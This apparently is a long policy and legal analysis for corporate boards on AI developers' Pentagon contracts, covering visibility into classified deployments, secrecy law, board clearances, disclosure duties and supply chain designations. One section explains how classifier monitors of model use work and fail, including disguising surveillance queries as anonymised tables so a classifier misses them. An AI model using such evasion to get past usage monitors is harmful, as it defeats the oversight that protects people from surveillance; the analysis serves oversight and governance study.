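GSA revised the clause and asked for comments again, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, in part because the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing rules before a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19 with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Any developer that sells through GSA needs to check how the final text affects its right to refuse.

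The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on October 20. They require vendors to document that their models are truthful and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with those principles is mandatory, but officials can adapt the wording to each purchase. The templates cover how a model answers and don't address what the Pentagon may use it for.

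### Which terms are public

Very little of this account is based on complete contracts. The journalist Jack Poulson notes that other transaction agreements do not even have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website.

| Term | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's any-lawful-use order | Published memorandum |
| OpenAI's limits of February 27 | Excerpts published by OpenAI; the government released a redacted contract |
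| OpenAI's additions of March 2 | Text published by OpenAI; Axios reported it before signing |
| Exclusion of the NSA | OpenAI's description; no contract wording published |
| OpenAI's right to terminate | OpenAI's description; no contract wording published |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Findings of the District Court; full policy for Pentagon work unpublished |
| Anthropic's offer of exceptions | Sworn declaration by Michael |
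| Google's "any lawful government purpose" | Press report from one anonymous source |
| xAI's terms | Press reports; no wording published |

### What directors should ask

Directors can see more of a contract than the public can, at least in its unclassified parts. They should make management explain how each clause would apply in a real case, but they do not need to draft the clauses themselves.

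- On the lawful-purposes grant, who decides whether a use is lawful? If the company's safeguards block a lawful request, has the company broken the contract?
- Can management name a weapon that Directive 3000.09 permits and the contract forbids? If not, the weapons clause gives the company a possible remedy but no additional limit.
- Would the surveillance clause allow the Tulsa query? The general counsel should answer in writing, and explain what "intentionally" excludes.
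- Which agencies and military units may use the model, and can an executive add another without asking the board?
- If the contract is supposed to fix today's law, which words do that, and do they cover the Pentagon's internal policies as well as statutes?
- Who can grant an exception to a red line, how quickly, and when will the board hear about it?
- If the government breaks a limit, can the company suspend that one use, or must it choose between continuing everything and withdrawing the model altogether? Does it have to keep working during the dispute?
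- Where a prime contractor or cloud provider stands in between, has it accepted the same limits, and does it have to report violations?

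## What a developer can see once a model runs on a classified network

A company can enforce a limit on use only if it can detect violations. Anthropic could not detect them on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI says it can, because it runs its own safeguards there and has staff with security clearances working beside the users.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an intelligence analyst has 40 reports about a compound and wants to know which vehicles visited it more than once. The analyst works in a Palantir application on a secret network, and the application uses Claude.

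The analyst logs in and types the question. The agency controls the network, so its administrators can normally record the analyst's activity and close the account. Palantir's software then assembles the prompt. It may add the reports, formatting instructions and database search results, so the text that reaches Claude can differ a good deal from what the analyst typed. Palantir's cleared engineers may be able to read the assembled prompt, depending on the access the agency gives them.

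A user's prompt goes to a copy of Claude on a cloud provider's classified servers, and Claude answers or refuses according to its training. Anthropic's earlier decisions can stop a request only if Claude refuses it, and nobody at Anthropic would know about the refusal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that a deployed copy is static. Anthropic cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

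Claude Gov's monitor also gives the prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. The court said that Anthropic cannot read the scores but did not say who can. If nobody at the Pentagon or its contractors reads them, a long run of alarming scores has no effect.

An analyst who gets an answer from the model may paste it into a briefing. Any logs stay with the agency and its contractors. If an officer later uses the briefing to plan a strike, the model's logs may not record it.

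### How firm the court's findings are

The findings rest on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, and the company had a strong interest in proving that it could not see into classified networks. The Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems, which a supplier without access cannot easily do. But the Pentagon knows its own networks and offered no evidence to contradict the executives.

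The government's position also changed. On March 17, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, adds that the company cannot operate or read any classifiers or other monitoring systems on its partners' platforms. The brief limits this statement to "existing arrangements", so a future contract directly with the Pentagon could give Anthropic more access.

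Anthropic still had influence over Claude because it had trained the model before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit stressed this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The majority wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one known case, the CDC had trouble with the commercial version.

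Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use through the model's training and through a contract. The trained refusals worked without anyone monitoring the model, but they covered only what it could recognize and had learned to refuse. Anthropic relied on the contract for the rest of its usage policy, and it had no way to detect a breach.

### What OpenAI's design would catch and miss

OpenAI can update its classifiers during the deployment, and it keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop" along with its engineers. It has not explained how it would use the classifiers and researchers to verify that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's red lines. It has not published whether the classifiers can block requests, which would make them much more powerful, or only record scores. "In the loop" could mean that researchers approve sensitive requests, read a sample of them afterward, or just advise the engineers.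 The contract's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might specify what the classifiers and researchers do.

The design would probably catch a crude violation. If an official asked for files on everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, the model might refuse, a classifier would very likely flag the wording, and a cleared researcher could read the exchange. OpenAI might also catch a more gradual violation if it keeps logs and compares an office's requests over several months.

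A classifier would do worse when the violation depends on facts outside the prompt. In the search for phones near a street in Tulsa, software could replace the street with coordinates and the owners with numbers, so the model would receive only a table and a request to find matches. The classifier might not recognize that the table describes Americans. It also cannot track an answer after an analyst copies it into another system.

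The number of requests also makes misuse hard to find. Suppose users send a million requests a week and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would produce about 10,100 alerts a week, of which 90 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would occupy about 42 people full time. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for rare misuse among many ordinary requests has the same problem.

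A reviewer who finds a real violation can discuss it with the customer and with colleagues who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work, but generally cannot share the classified details with an uncleared manager. The reviewer might be free to ask for more staff, or to say that a cleared executive should look into a problem. Even the number of alerts could be classified, depending on the government's rules for that program. Under OpenAI's design, a few employees may therefore know about a violation while the people who decide whether to keep the contract do not. Those employees also need the customer's permission to stay on the network, which could make them reluctant to accuse the customer of anything.

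| Point in the process | Claude through Palantir | OpenAI's described design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | The agency and perhaps Palantir, but not Anthropic | The agency, OpenAI's classifiers and perhaps its cleared staff |
| Scoring the prompt | A monitor records a score that Anthropic cannot read | OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers |
| Blocking the request | Only a refusal that Anthropic trained in beforehand | A trained refusal; whether classifiers can block is unpublished |
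| Shutting down the model | Anthropic cannot | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach; any technical means is unpublished |
| Following the answer afterward | Neither Anthropic nor its monitor can | No means described |

If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, the company has more power over a live operation than Anthropic ever had. A badly timed update could stop the model from answering mid-mission, which is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had agreed to let the model be used for all lawful purposes. But that would mean the Pentagon will accept a supplier's access to its systems if it trusts the supplier.

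### Does staying in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI's argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. No independent test of this claim appears to be public.

The claim is right about drones that must keep working without a data link. A large model can also easily take two seconds to reply. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 55 meters in that time, so the model would be a poor choice for steering in the last moments of an attack.

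Choosing a target can be much slower. A drone could circle above a road and send a picture to the cloud every few seconds over a working satellite link. The model could match a truck to the description it was given and return an instruction to attack, while simple software on the drone did the steering. This drone would count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even though the model ran only in the cloud.

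The D.C. Circuit, drawing on Anthropic's evidence, described a similar scenario in which Claude could identify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack were met, and launch a strike. Claude would not have to run on the weapon to do any of this.

Engineers could also use a cloud model to build a weapon that works without it. The model might write targeting code, or label thousands of images to train a smaller model that fits on a drone.

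OpenAI has safeguards besides its cloud-only rule. If developers tried to use its model to power an autonomous weapon, the model might refuse, a classifier might detect a stream of aerial images, and OpenAI's engineers might see them connecting the system to the weapon. Together, these safeguards would make such a project hard to hide. But OpenAI goes too far in saying its models "cannot" power autonomous weapons, and the cloud-only rule supports that claim less than the company suggests.

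### The contractor in between

A developer can see even less when a prime contractor is involved, because the contractor builds the product that people use. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of a Palantir application. Palantir often uses them to make its software easier to operate, or for certain kinds of data mining. Anthropic could know that Claude was on the platform without knowing which applications used it, and an analyst might not know which lines on the screen came from Claude.

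Anthropic therefore learns about many uses only if a contractor tells it. Contractors sometimes ask first. In September 2025, Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. But contractors ask only if they suspect that the policy forbids a use and care about the answer. According to Albergotti, Palantir does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, as a matter of principle. Palantir also has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

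### The question about the January 2026 operation

In early January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, though Albergotti judges that it played no meaningful role in the seizure. President Trump and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then publicly discussed how the raid had worked. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that anyone at Anthropic paying attention had good reason to ask whether and how the military had used the company's technology.

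By the Pentagon's account, an Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, became alarmed, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) quotes a senior administration official as saying that the Anthropic official's question implied the company "might not approve" if the military had used Claude.

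SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays another version, from the Wall Street Journal, in which the question sounds more technical. In that version, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how Claude had been deployed, rather than whether it had been.

Anthropic denied the Pentagon's account. It told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". It later called the story of the Palantir exchange false.

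The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical question at a routine meeting, and the Pentagon's account depends on what a Palantir executive inferred from such a question. Neither side has published what was said or named who said it.

Hegseth raised the matter with Amodei on February 24. Amodei replied that Anthropic had expressed no such concerns and had discussed only normal operating business with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The government does not dispute that Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its tools.

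Michael cited the episode against the company anyway in the March 2 memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, and wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted that use.

The complaint reflected military planners' fear that a Palantir product might become unavailable during a mission because a company further down the supply chain objected. Michael said on a podcast that it was a shock to discover how much the department relied on Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials also claimed that Amodei, discussing a hypothetical missile attack on the United States, had said the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work something out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and said it had agreed to let the military use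 Claude for missile defense.

Judges have described the raid question differently. The District Court could not tell from the government's evidence whether the Anthropic executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. It found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit majority, probably referring to the same exchange, described a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority thought this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Michael's memorandum used the milder word "questioned".

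Anthropic had almost no way to learn about the use except by asking Palantir. Directors of a company in that position face an awkward choice, because a customer may take questions from staff after an operation as a judgment on it, but without asking, the company won't know whether the customer kept its promises. Agreeing in the contract to regular reports, before any particular operation, would make the question less provocative.

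### Substitutes for direct sight

Tests before deployment are the most developed substitute for monitoring a model in use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare the answers with baselines and with human responses. A developer can also run its own tests before delivery, for example measuring how often the government version agrees to compile files on protesters. A board can see those results if the tests use no classified material.

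But testing a model doesn't show what the customer will ask it to do. It can also miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. The government has made this point itself. Courthouse News reported that by the oral argument in May 2026, the debate had moved from a shutdown in the middle of an operation to limits in future models that the Pentagon might not detect.

A company could instead ask the agency to attest, perhaps every quarter, that its users had respected the red lines. No leading AI company is publicly known to have such an agreement. The Pentagon readily demands certifications from its own suppliers, and an official told Fox News that it might require all its vendors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models. A supplier that certifies falsely to get paid risks triple damages, but suppliers have no comparable claim against an agency that attests falsely.

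Attestations also depend on what the signer knows and how the signer reads the contract. One official can hardly know what thousands of users typed. And an official who believes the Tulsa search is not "surveillance" could honestly attest that no surveillance took place.

Inspectors general, the independent investigators inside federal agencies, have the clearances and access to records that companies lack. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit a classified program and interview the people who use it. The defense secretary can legally stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence matters to protect national security, but Congress must then be told. Inspectors general report to their agency's head and to Congress, so the supplier may never see what they find. Their independence has also been less secure since President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more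 than a dozen others in January 2025.

OpenAI expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers and cloud providers. The company describes the group as a forum for discussing new capabilities, privacy and national security. It does not suggest that members will review how the military has used their models.

Congress has the strongest powers of any outside body. Its armed services and intelligence committees can demand classified briefings and cut off money, but they rely heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the law required him to explain to the committees which less drastic measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters without this explanation, and Congress did not ask for more, according to the District Court. Even if a committee learned in a classified briefing that a model had been misused, its members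 generally could not tell the developer's uncleared directors.

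## What secrecy law lets directors know and lets the company disclose

A director of an AI company has no automatic right to learn what the company does on classified networks. Federal security rules determine who may know, and they let most directors serve without a clearance. The company has more control over what it tells investors and the public, but it cannot use secrecy to justify a misleading statement.

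### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before it or its employees may see classified information. The clearance is a finding about the company and its leaders, and the government decides separately whether a building is fit to store secrets. For most Pentagon contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the finding under 32 CFR Part 117. These rules were only Pentagon policy until the department made them a federal regulation in February 2021, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*.

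A company cannot apply for its own clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The federal regulation *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, published online in the eCFR, requires the company to be organized and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and be free of foreign control that would endanger secrets.

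Three positions require a clearance at the same level as the company's. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the cleared operation, the facility security officer manages the protection of classified information, and the insider threat official looks for insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these positions. All of them are held by employees, so a company can meet the requirement without clearing any outside directors.

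eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and does not let that official delegate this accountability to a subordinate. So at least one senior person must know about the company's own classified work, but the rule does not require an agency to tell that person how its analysts use the company's product.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's limits on military use were in place at the time, and the court took this as a sign that the Pentagon had not considered the limits a security risk. The clearance means that at least one Anthropic employee is eligible for top secret information. It is not public whether Dario Amodei or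 any outside director is eligible.

Anthropic's clearance also did not let it see the Pentagon's prompts. A clearance allows a company to receive the secrets an agency chooses to share, and the Pentagon did not share its prompts.

### How boards exclude their own members

A cleared company must give the government a list of its key managers. The list includes anyone with a majority stake and anyone who can influence the company's management or its classified work, which includes directors. For each listed person outside the three required positions, the agency can either require a clearance or let the company formally exclude the person from classified information.

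Suppose only the chief executive on a seven-member board holds a clearance. If the agency agrees, the board can pass a resolution excluding the other six from access to classified information and send the government a copy. A director with a secret clearance can be excluded from top secret information only.

The required wording is awkward for a board that wants to oversee military sales. The resolution must declare that the excluded director "will not require" classified information and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely ..." how the company performs classified contracts. Yet the whole board can normally tell management to suspend a contract or refuse to renew it.

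The sensible reading is that the wording concerns one uncleared person interfering with secret work, but leaves the board free to decide what the company sells. Still, if six excluded directors voted to stop selling to the Pentagon over a red line, officials could argue that the resolutions had been wrong. DCSA might then demand that some of the six get clearances. No public dispute appears to have tested this.

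Large companies can separate their boards from classified work even further by using a subsidiary. DCSA considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately, and an exclusion resolution can exclude a whole company, as well as a person, from access to classified information. Google, for example, sells to government through a subsidiary called Google Public Sector. If DCSA agreed to exclude the parent, all of Alphabet's directors could be without access, but whether they are is not public.

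Directors get one regular report under these rules. The company must inspect its own security program at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify to the government that the other key managers have heard the results. The inspection includes computer security and insider threats. A board could receive an excellent report every year without learning anything about how the customer uses the model.

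### Need-to-know and special access programs

A director needs more than a clearance to see classified information. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024) defines an authorized person as someone who is eligible for access, has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and has a need-to-know. Whoever holds the information decides whether a person has a need-to-know, usually based on whether the person must have the information to carry out a classified contract.

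Oversight is hard to justify under that test. An engineer needs the network diagram to repair the system, but a director who wants to check whether the Pentagon respects the company's red lines is protecting the company, and an official could reasonably say that the contract can be carried out without this. The same problem affects retired generals and intelligence chiefs on AI companies' boards. Their experience helps them ask good questions, but their old clearances do not give them access to the company's current programs.

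Special access programs, to which the Pentagon plans to extend frontier models, have even stricter rules. Each contract imposes the extra rules, and according to the eCFR, a company must accept them before it can begin negotiations to join the program. Management may have to agree to the secrecy terms before anyone can tell the board what the program is for. The defense secretary or the deputy secretary can also remove such a program from DCSA's oversight, so the agency that cleared the company may not supervise the work.

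### Foreign investors and government security committees

AI developers raise money abroad. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank, a Japanese company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, while the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. A foreign investor becomes a problem for a facility clearance if it has the power to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. The agency calls this foreign ownership, control or influence, and can require the company to change its board to address it.

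DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the main arrangements, with examples.

| Arrangement | Investor's position | What happens to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director, such as a British citizen with 10 percent | The board bars the investor from classified information and certifies this every year |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but does not control the company, such as a Danish company with 25 percent | At least one cleared outsider joins the board |
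| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Three cleared outsiders sit with one or two cleared executives and one or two uncleared directors who represent the investor |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controls the company | Three cleared US citizens join the board and vote the foreign shares; the investor keeps a say over a few steps, such as a sale or bankruptcy |

A special security agreement lets the foreign owner keep some influence over the business, so the company may need a further government finding before it can access top secret material. A company under a proxy agreement, which removes nearly all of the owner's power, does not need this finding.

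The percentages are only illustrations, and the investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that stakes of 5 percent or more can require a resolution or a security control agreement, and that a veto over board decisions can call for a stronger arrangement. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside investors have little power to choose directors, so a resolution would probably be enough for most foreign shareholders in either company. Neither company has published what arrangement it has, if any.

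Anthropic's new voting structure could raise a question about foreign influence. According to Anthropic, the founders' jointly owned company was to receive its 50.1 percent of the general vote just before the public share sale closed. Cleared companies must file a new disclosure when their ownership changes significantly. If any founder or trustee were a foreign citizen, DCSA would presumably have to consider how much influence that person had.

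All of these arrangements except the resolution require a government security committee, a permanent committee of cleared directors advised by the company's security officer. The committee makes sure that the company protects its secrets and reports violations, and DCSA meets with it at least once a year. So a developer under foreign control must have directors who can discuss classified work, while one owned entirely by Americans need not have any outside director who can. But the committee has no duty to ask whether an agency is misusing the model.

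### Cleared board committees at defense contractors

Some established defense contractors have set up cleared committees voluntarily. Lockheed Martin has a Classified Business and Security Committee of independent directors with security clearances. At least one member must also sit on the audit committee, so someone who oversees the classified programs also helps oversee the company's accounts. Lockheed Martin's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) reports that the committee had five members and met three times in 2025, half as often as the full board. The committee reviewed the operational and financial risks of classified programs, how they fit the company's strategy, and the security of people, buildings and data.

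The committee also covers classified AI, while the full board keeps the main responsibility for AI in general. A similar committee at Cubic, a maker of military training systems, was responsible for reviewing classified programs with special operational or reputational risks. A frontier model on a secret network would fit that description well.

A cleared committee can tell the full board only part of what it knows. Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* requires the committee to report its actions at the next board meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level". The board can generally revise or reverse those actions, but that power is hard to use well when the committee cannot fully explain its decision.

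Suppose such a committee existed at an AI developer and learned from cleared engineers that an agency was breaking a contract limit. The committee could not describe the program to the other directors. It might be able to tell them that it had found a serious contract problem and recommended against renewal, if the government agreed that those statements were unclassified. The other directors would then have to vote largely on trust, because a committee member who told them more could be committing a crime.

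Companies can discuss a classified program's finances more easily than the work itself. In July 2025, Lockheed announced a $950 million charge on a classified aeronautics program without identifying the program. Lockheed's shares fell almost 11 percent that day, and a shareholder sued, accusing the company of overstating its ability to deliver on its contracts (Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025)). A second suit, filed on the company's behalf, alleged that its leaders had also given shareholders misleading proxy statements (Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025)). Lockheed said it would defend itself vigorously against the first suit (KERA News' *Lockheed Martin sued over billions in reported losses* (2025)).

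The losses show that a company can have a cleared committee and still face an expensive surprise. They do not prove that the committee failed, since secret aircraft programs are risky and the committee may have pressed management hard.

A committee of cleared directors is also an imperfect fit for AI companies. Lockheed builds its classified products, so cleared directors can question employees who know a great deal about them. Anthropic's employees could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so a cleared committee there would have had little to review. Such a committee would suit OpenAI better, because its cleared staff work beside the users. None of the leading AI developers is publicly known to have one.

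### What investors can learn

American securities law has a narrow national security exception. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) excuses a person from those duties only when the head of a federal agency has issued a specific written directive under authority from the president. The directive must state the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency renews it. The agency must also send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary.

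An agency could use such a directive to have a supplier record a secret payment under a false description. A company can't invoke the exception itself, and a classified contract alone doesn't trigger it. The exception covers only books and controls. It does not permit a company to deceive investors, and it does not change directors' duties to the company under Delaware law.

A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule keeps classified information out of companies' public filings. Companies usually do what Lockheed did and disclose the financial effect but leave out the program.

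Anthropic's S-1 prospectus discusses government risk at length. Risk factors fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also lists lost revenue and business disruption among the risks. The company also warns that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

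These warnings are about what the government might do to Anthropic. It would be equally useful to warn investors that Anthropic cannot check whether the Pentagon follows the company's usage policy. The court case had made that fact public by August 2026, and disclosing it reveals no secrets.

A risk factor can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook partly on this theory, because the company had warned that others might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that they already had. An AI developer could have the same problem if it warns that customers "may" violate its limits when its cleared staff have already found a violation.

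Under section 11 of the Securities Act, directors can be personally liable for material errors in any part of a registration statement filed while they were on the board. They have a defense if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe that the statement was true. Carelessness can defeat that defense, and a Delaware exculpation clause does not remove this liability. No one can reasonably expect an uncleared director to inspect a classified system, but the director can ask a cleared executive whether every sentence about government work is accurate. The company can then delete any sentence the executive will not confirm.

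### Promises about red lines

Companies do not have to reveal everything investors would like to know. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but a half-truth can. So a developer that says nothing about military use has less legal risk than one that makes reassuring statements. The rule also covers sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI, whose investors and employees have sold many.

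The risk a promise creates depends on what it claims. "We oppose mass surveillance" is a statement of values, and a court would probably find it too vague to support a suit. "Our contract forbids mass surveillance" is a claim about a document, so any director can have a lawyer check it. "No customer uses our model for mass surveillance" is a claim about events on a network the company may be unable to see, so a careful board should not let anyone make it.

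Adding "we believe" to a statement gives a company only partial protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a chief executive says "we believe the Pentagon respects our limits", investors may assume that somebody has checked, but nobody at Anthropic could have done so. OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance has a stronger basis, but its directors should know how the verification works before the company repeats the claim to investors.

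Even a false promise might never lead to liability, because a plaintiff has to show that it was untrue, and the proof may be classified.

### Secrets in court

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the accident report, and the Air Force refused to release it. The Court held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. It sided with the government without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, the families said it contained evidence of negligence and no real secrets.

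Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it can do so in a suit between private parties. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The court concluded that continuing the case would create an unjustifiable risk of exposing secrets. Victims of an AI-assisted operation who sued the developer could face the same obstacle.

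Secrecy could also prevent a developer from getting a ruling in its own lawsuit. Two contractors fought the Navy for two decades over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy canceled in 1991. They argued that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court decided in 2011 that courts could not judge this defense without exposing secrets, and that the Navy could not win its own claim either. It left each side with the money it already had. By the same reasoning, a developer that accuses the Pentagon of crossing a red line on a classified network may never get a ruling, which makes a contractual right to suspend service more valuable than a right to sue.

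Under the state secrets privilege, a court might dismiss a shareholder's suit against directors if they could defend themselves only by revealing secrets. But the government would have to assert the privilege, and directors who had just fought with the Pentagon could hardly count on it to do so.

### California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the law lists, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The law also bans materially false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

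The law does not regulate most military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company can also redact its published documents to protect national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A director without a security clearance could at least ask to see that description.

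SB 53 can still apply to some facts about a government model. If a developer promises in its published framework to run certain tests on every new frontier model, but skips them for the version it sells to the Pentagon, it may have broken the law even if no agency misuses the model. Directors can check whether the company ran the tests without seeing classified documents, provided the tests themselves were unclassified.

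The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A version of a frontier model built only for armed forces would therefore be exempt, but a commercial version also sold to an army would remain subject to the rules for the civilian market. As a result, a board gets some information under the act about the commercial model's risks but almost no information about its use in war.

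### Can a director who may not know still oversee?

The best argument that a director can meet the duty of oversight is that the duty requires a good-faith effort, not complete knowledge, and obeying a law that forbids a director to know something is hardly bad faith. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, board committees and suitable experts. A director can ask a cleared general counsel whether the company is breaking any law on the classified program, and record the answer. Directors can also check, largely from unclassified records, whether the company is meeting many of its own legal obligations, such as submitting accurate invoices and certifications.

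The best argument on the other side is that the board chose to be uninformed. It let the company sell to a customer the board could not monitor, then passed resolutions saying its members would not need to know classified information. It could have recruited directors who could get clearances, as Lockheed did, or insisted on unclassified reports before the company signed the contract. A board that leaves everything classified to management resembles Blue Bell's, which left food safety to managers and regulators.

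For an individual director, the argument from good faith seems stronger, since no court is likely to find someone disloyal for lacking a clearance. Whether the board as a whole is protected depends on whether someone with a clearance has the job of bringing it bad news. If the board has one reliable channel of that kind, it would very probably be safe from liability, even if the channel failed. Without one, it would be exposed if the company broke the law and a court considered the classified work central to its business. It may be hard to show that the work is central while defense contracts bring in a small share of revenue.

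The security rules bind AI developers directly, so the duty of oversight clearly covers whether the company is protecting the government's secrets. Whether the government is keeping its promises to the company is usually a business matter, as in the hypothetical case of an agency that used a model for surveillance. Directors therefore have the firmest legal reason to monitor how the company protects secrets, even though the Pentagon already inspects that.

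## How governments press companies to drop limits

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can stop buying from it and needs almost no legal reason. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further against Anthropic. It declared the company a supply chain risk, told military contractors to stop doing business with it, and threatened to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Two courts have since reached opposite results on these measures, partly because they applied different statutes.

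### Ending the contract or barring the company

The government may end most contracts for its own convenience, and it can let an agreement lapse without giving a reason. Anthropic never disputed this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another vendor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Officials can debar a company they think is unfit for any government work, which shuts it out of new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Debarment is mainly a response to fraud, other serious misconduct or bad performance, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon instead used two statutes written to protect government computer systems from tampering.

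### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 because it feared that the global trade in information technology exposed the Pentagon to attack. The statute lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those that run weapons or support intelligence work. It applies only when the danger is that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

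To use this power, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute doesn't let the secretary bar a supplier from selling to other agencies, or bar defense contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

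The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers more kinds of technology, and heads of civilian agencies can use it too. It defines the danger more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. An agency can bar contracts with a supplier and can stop its contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency.

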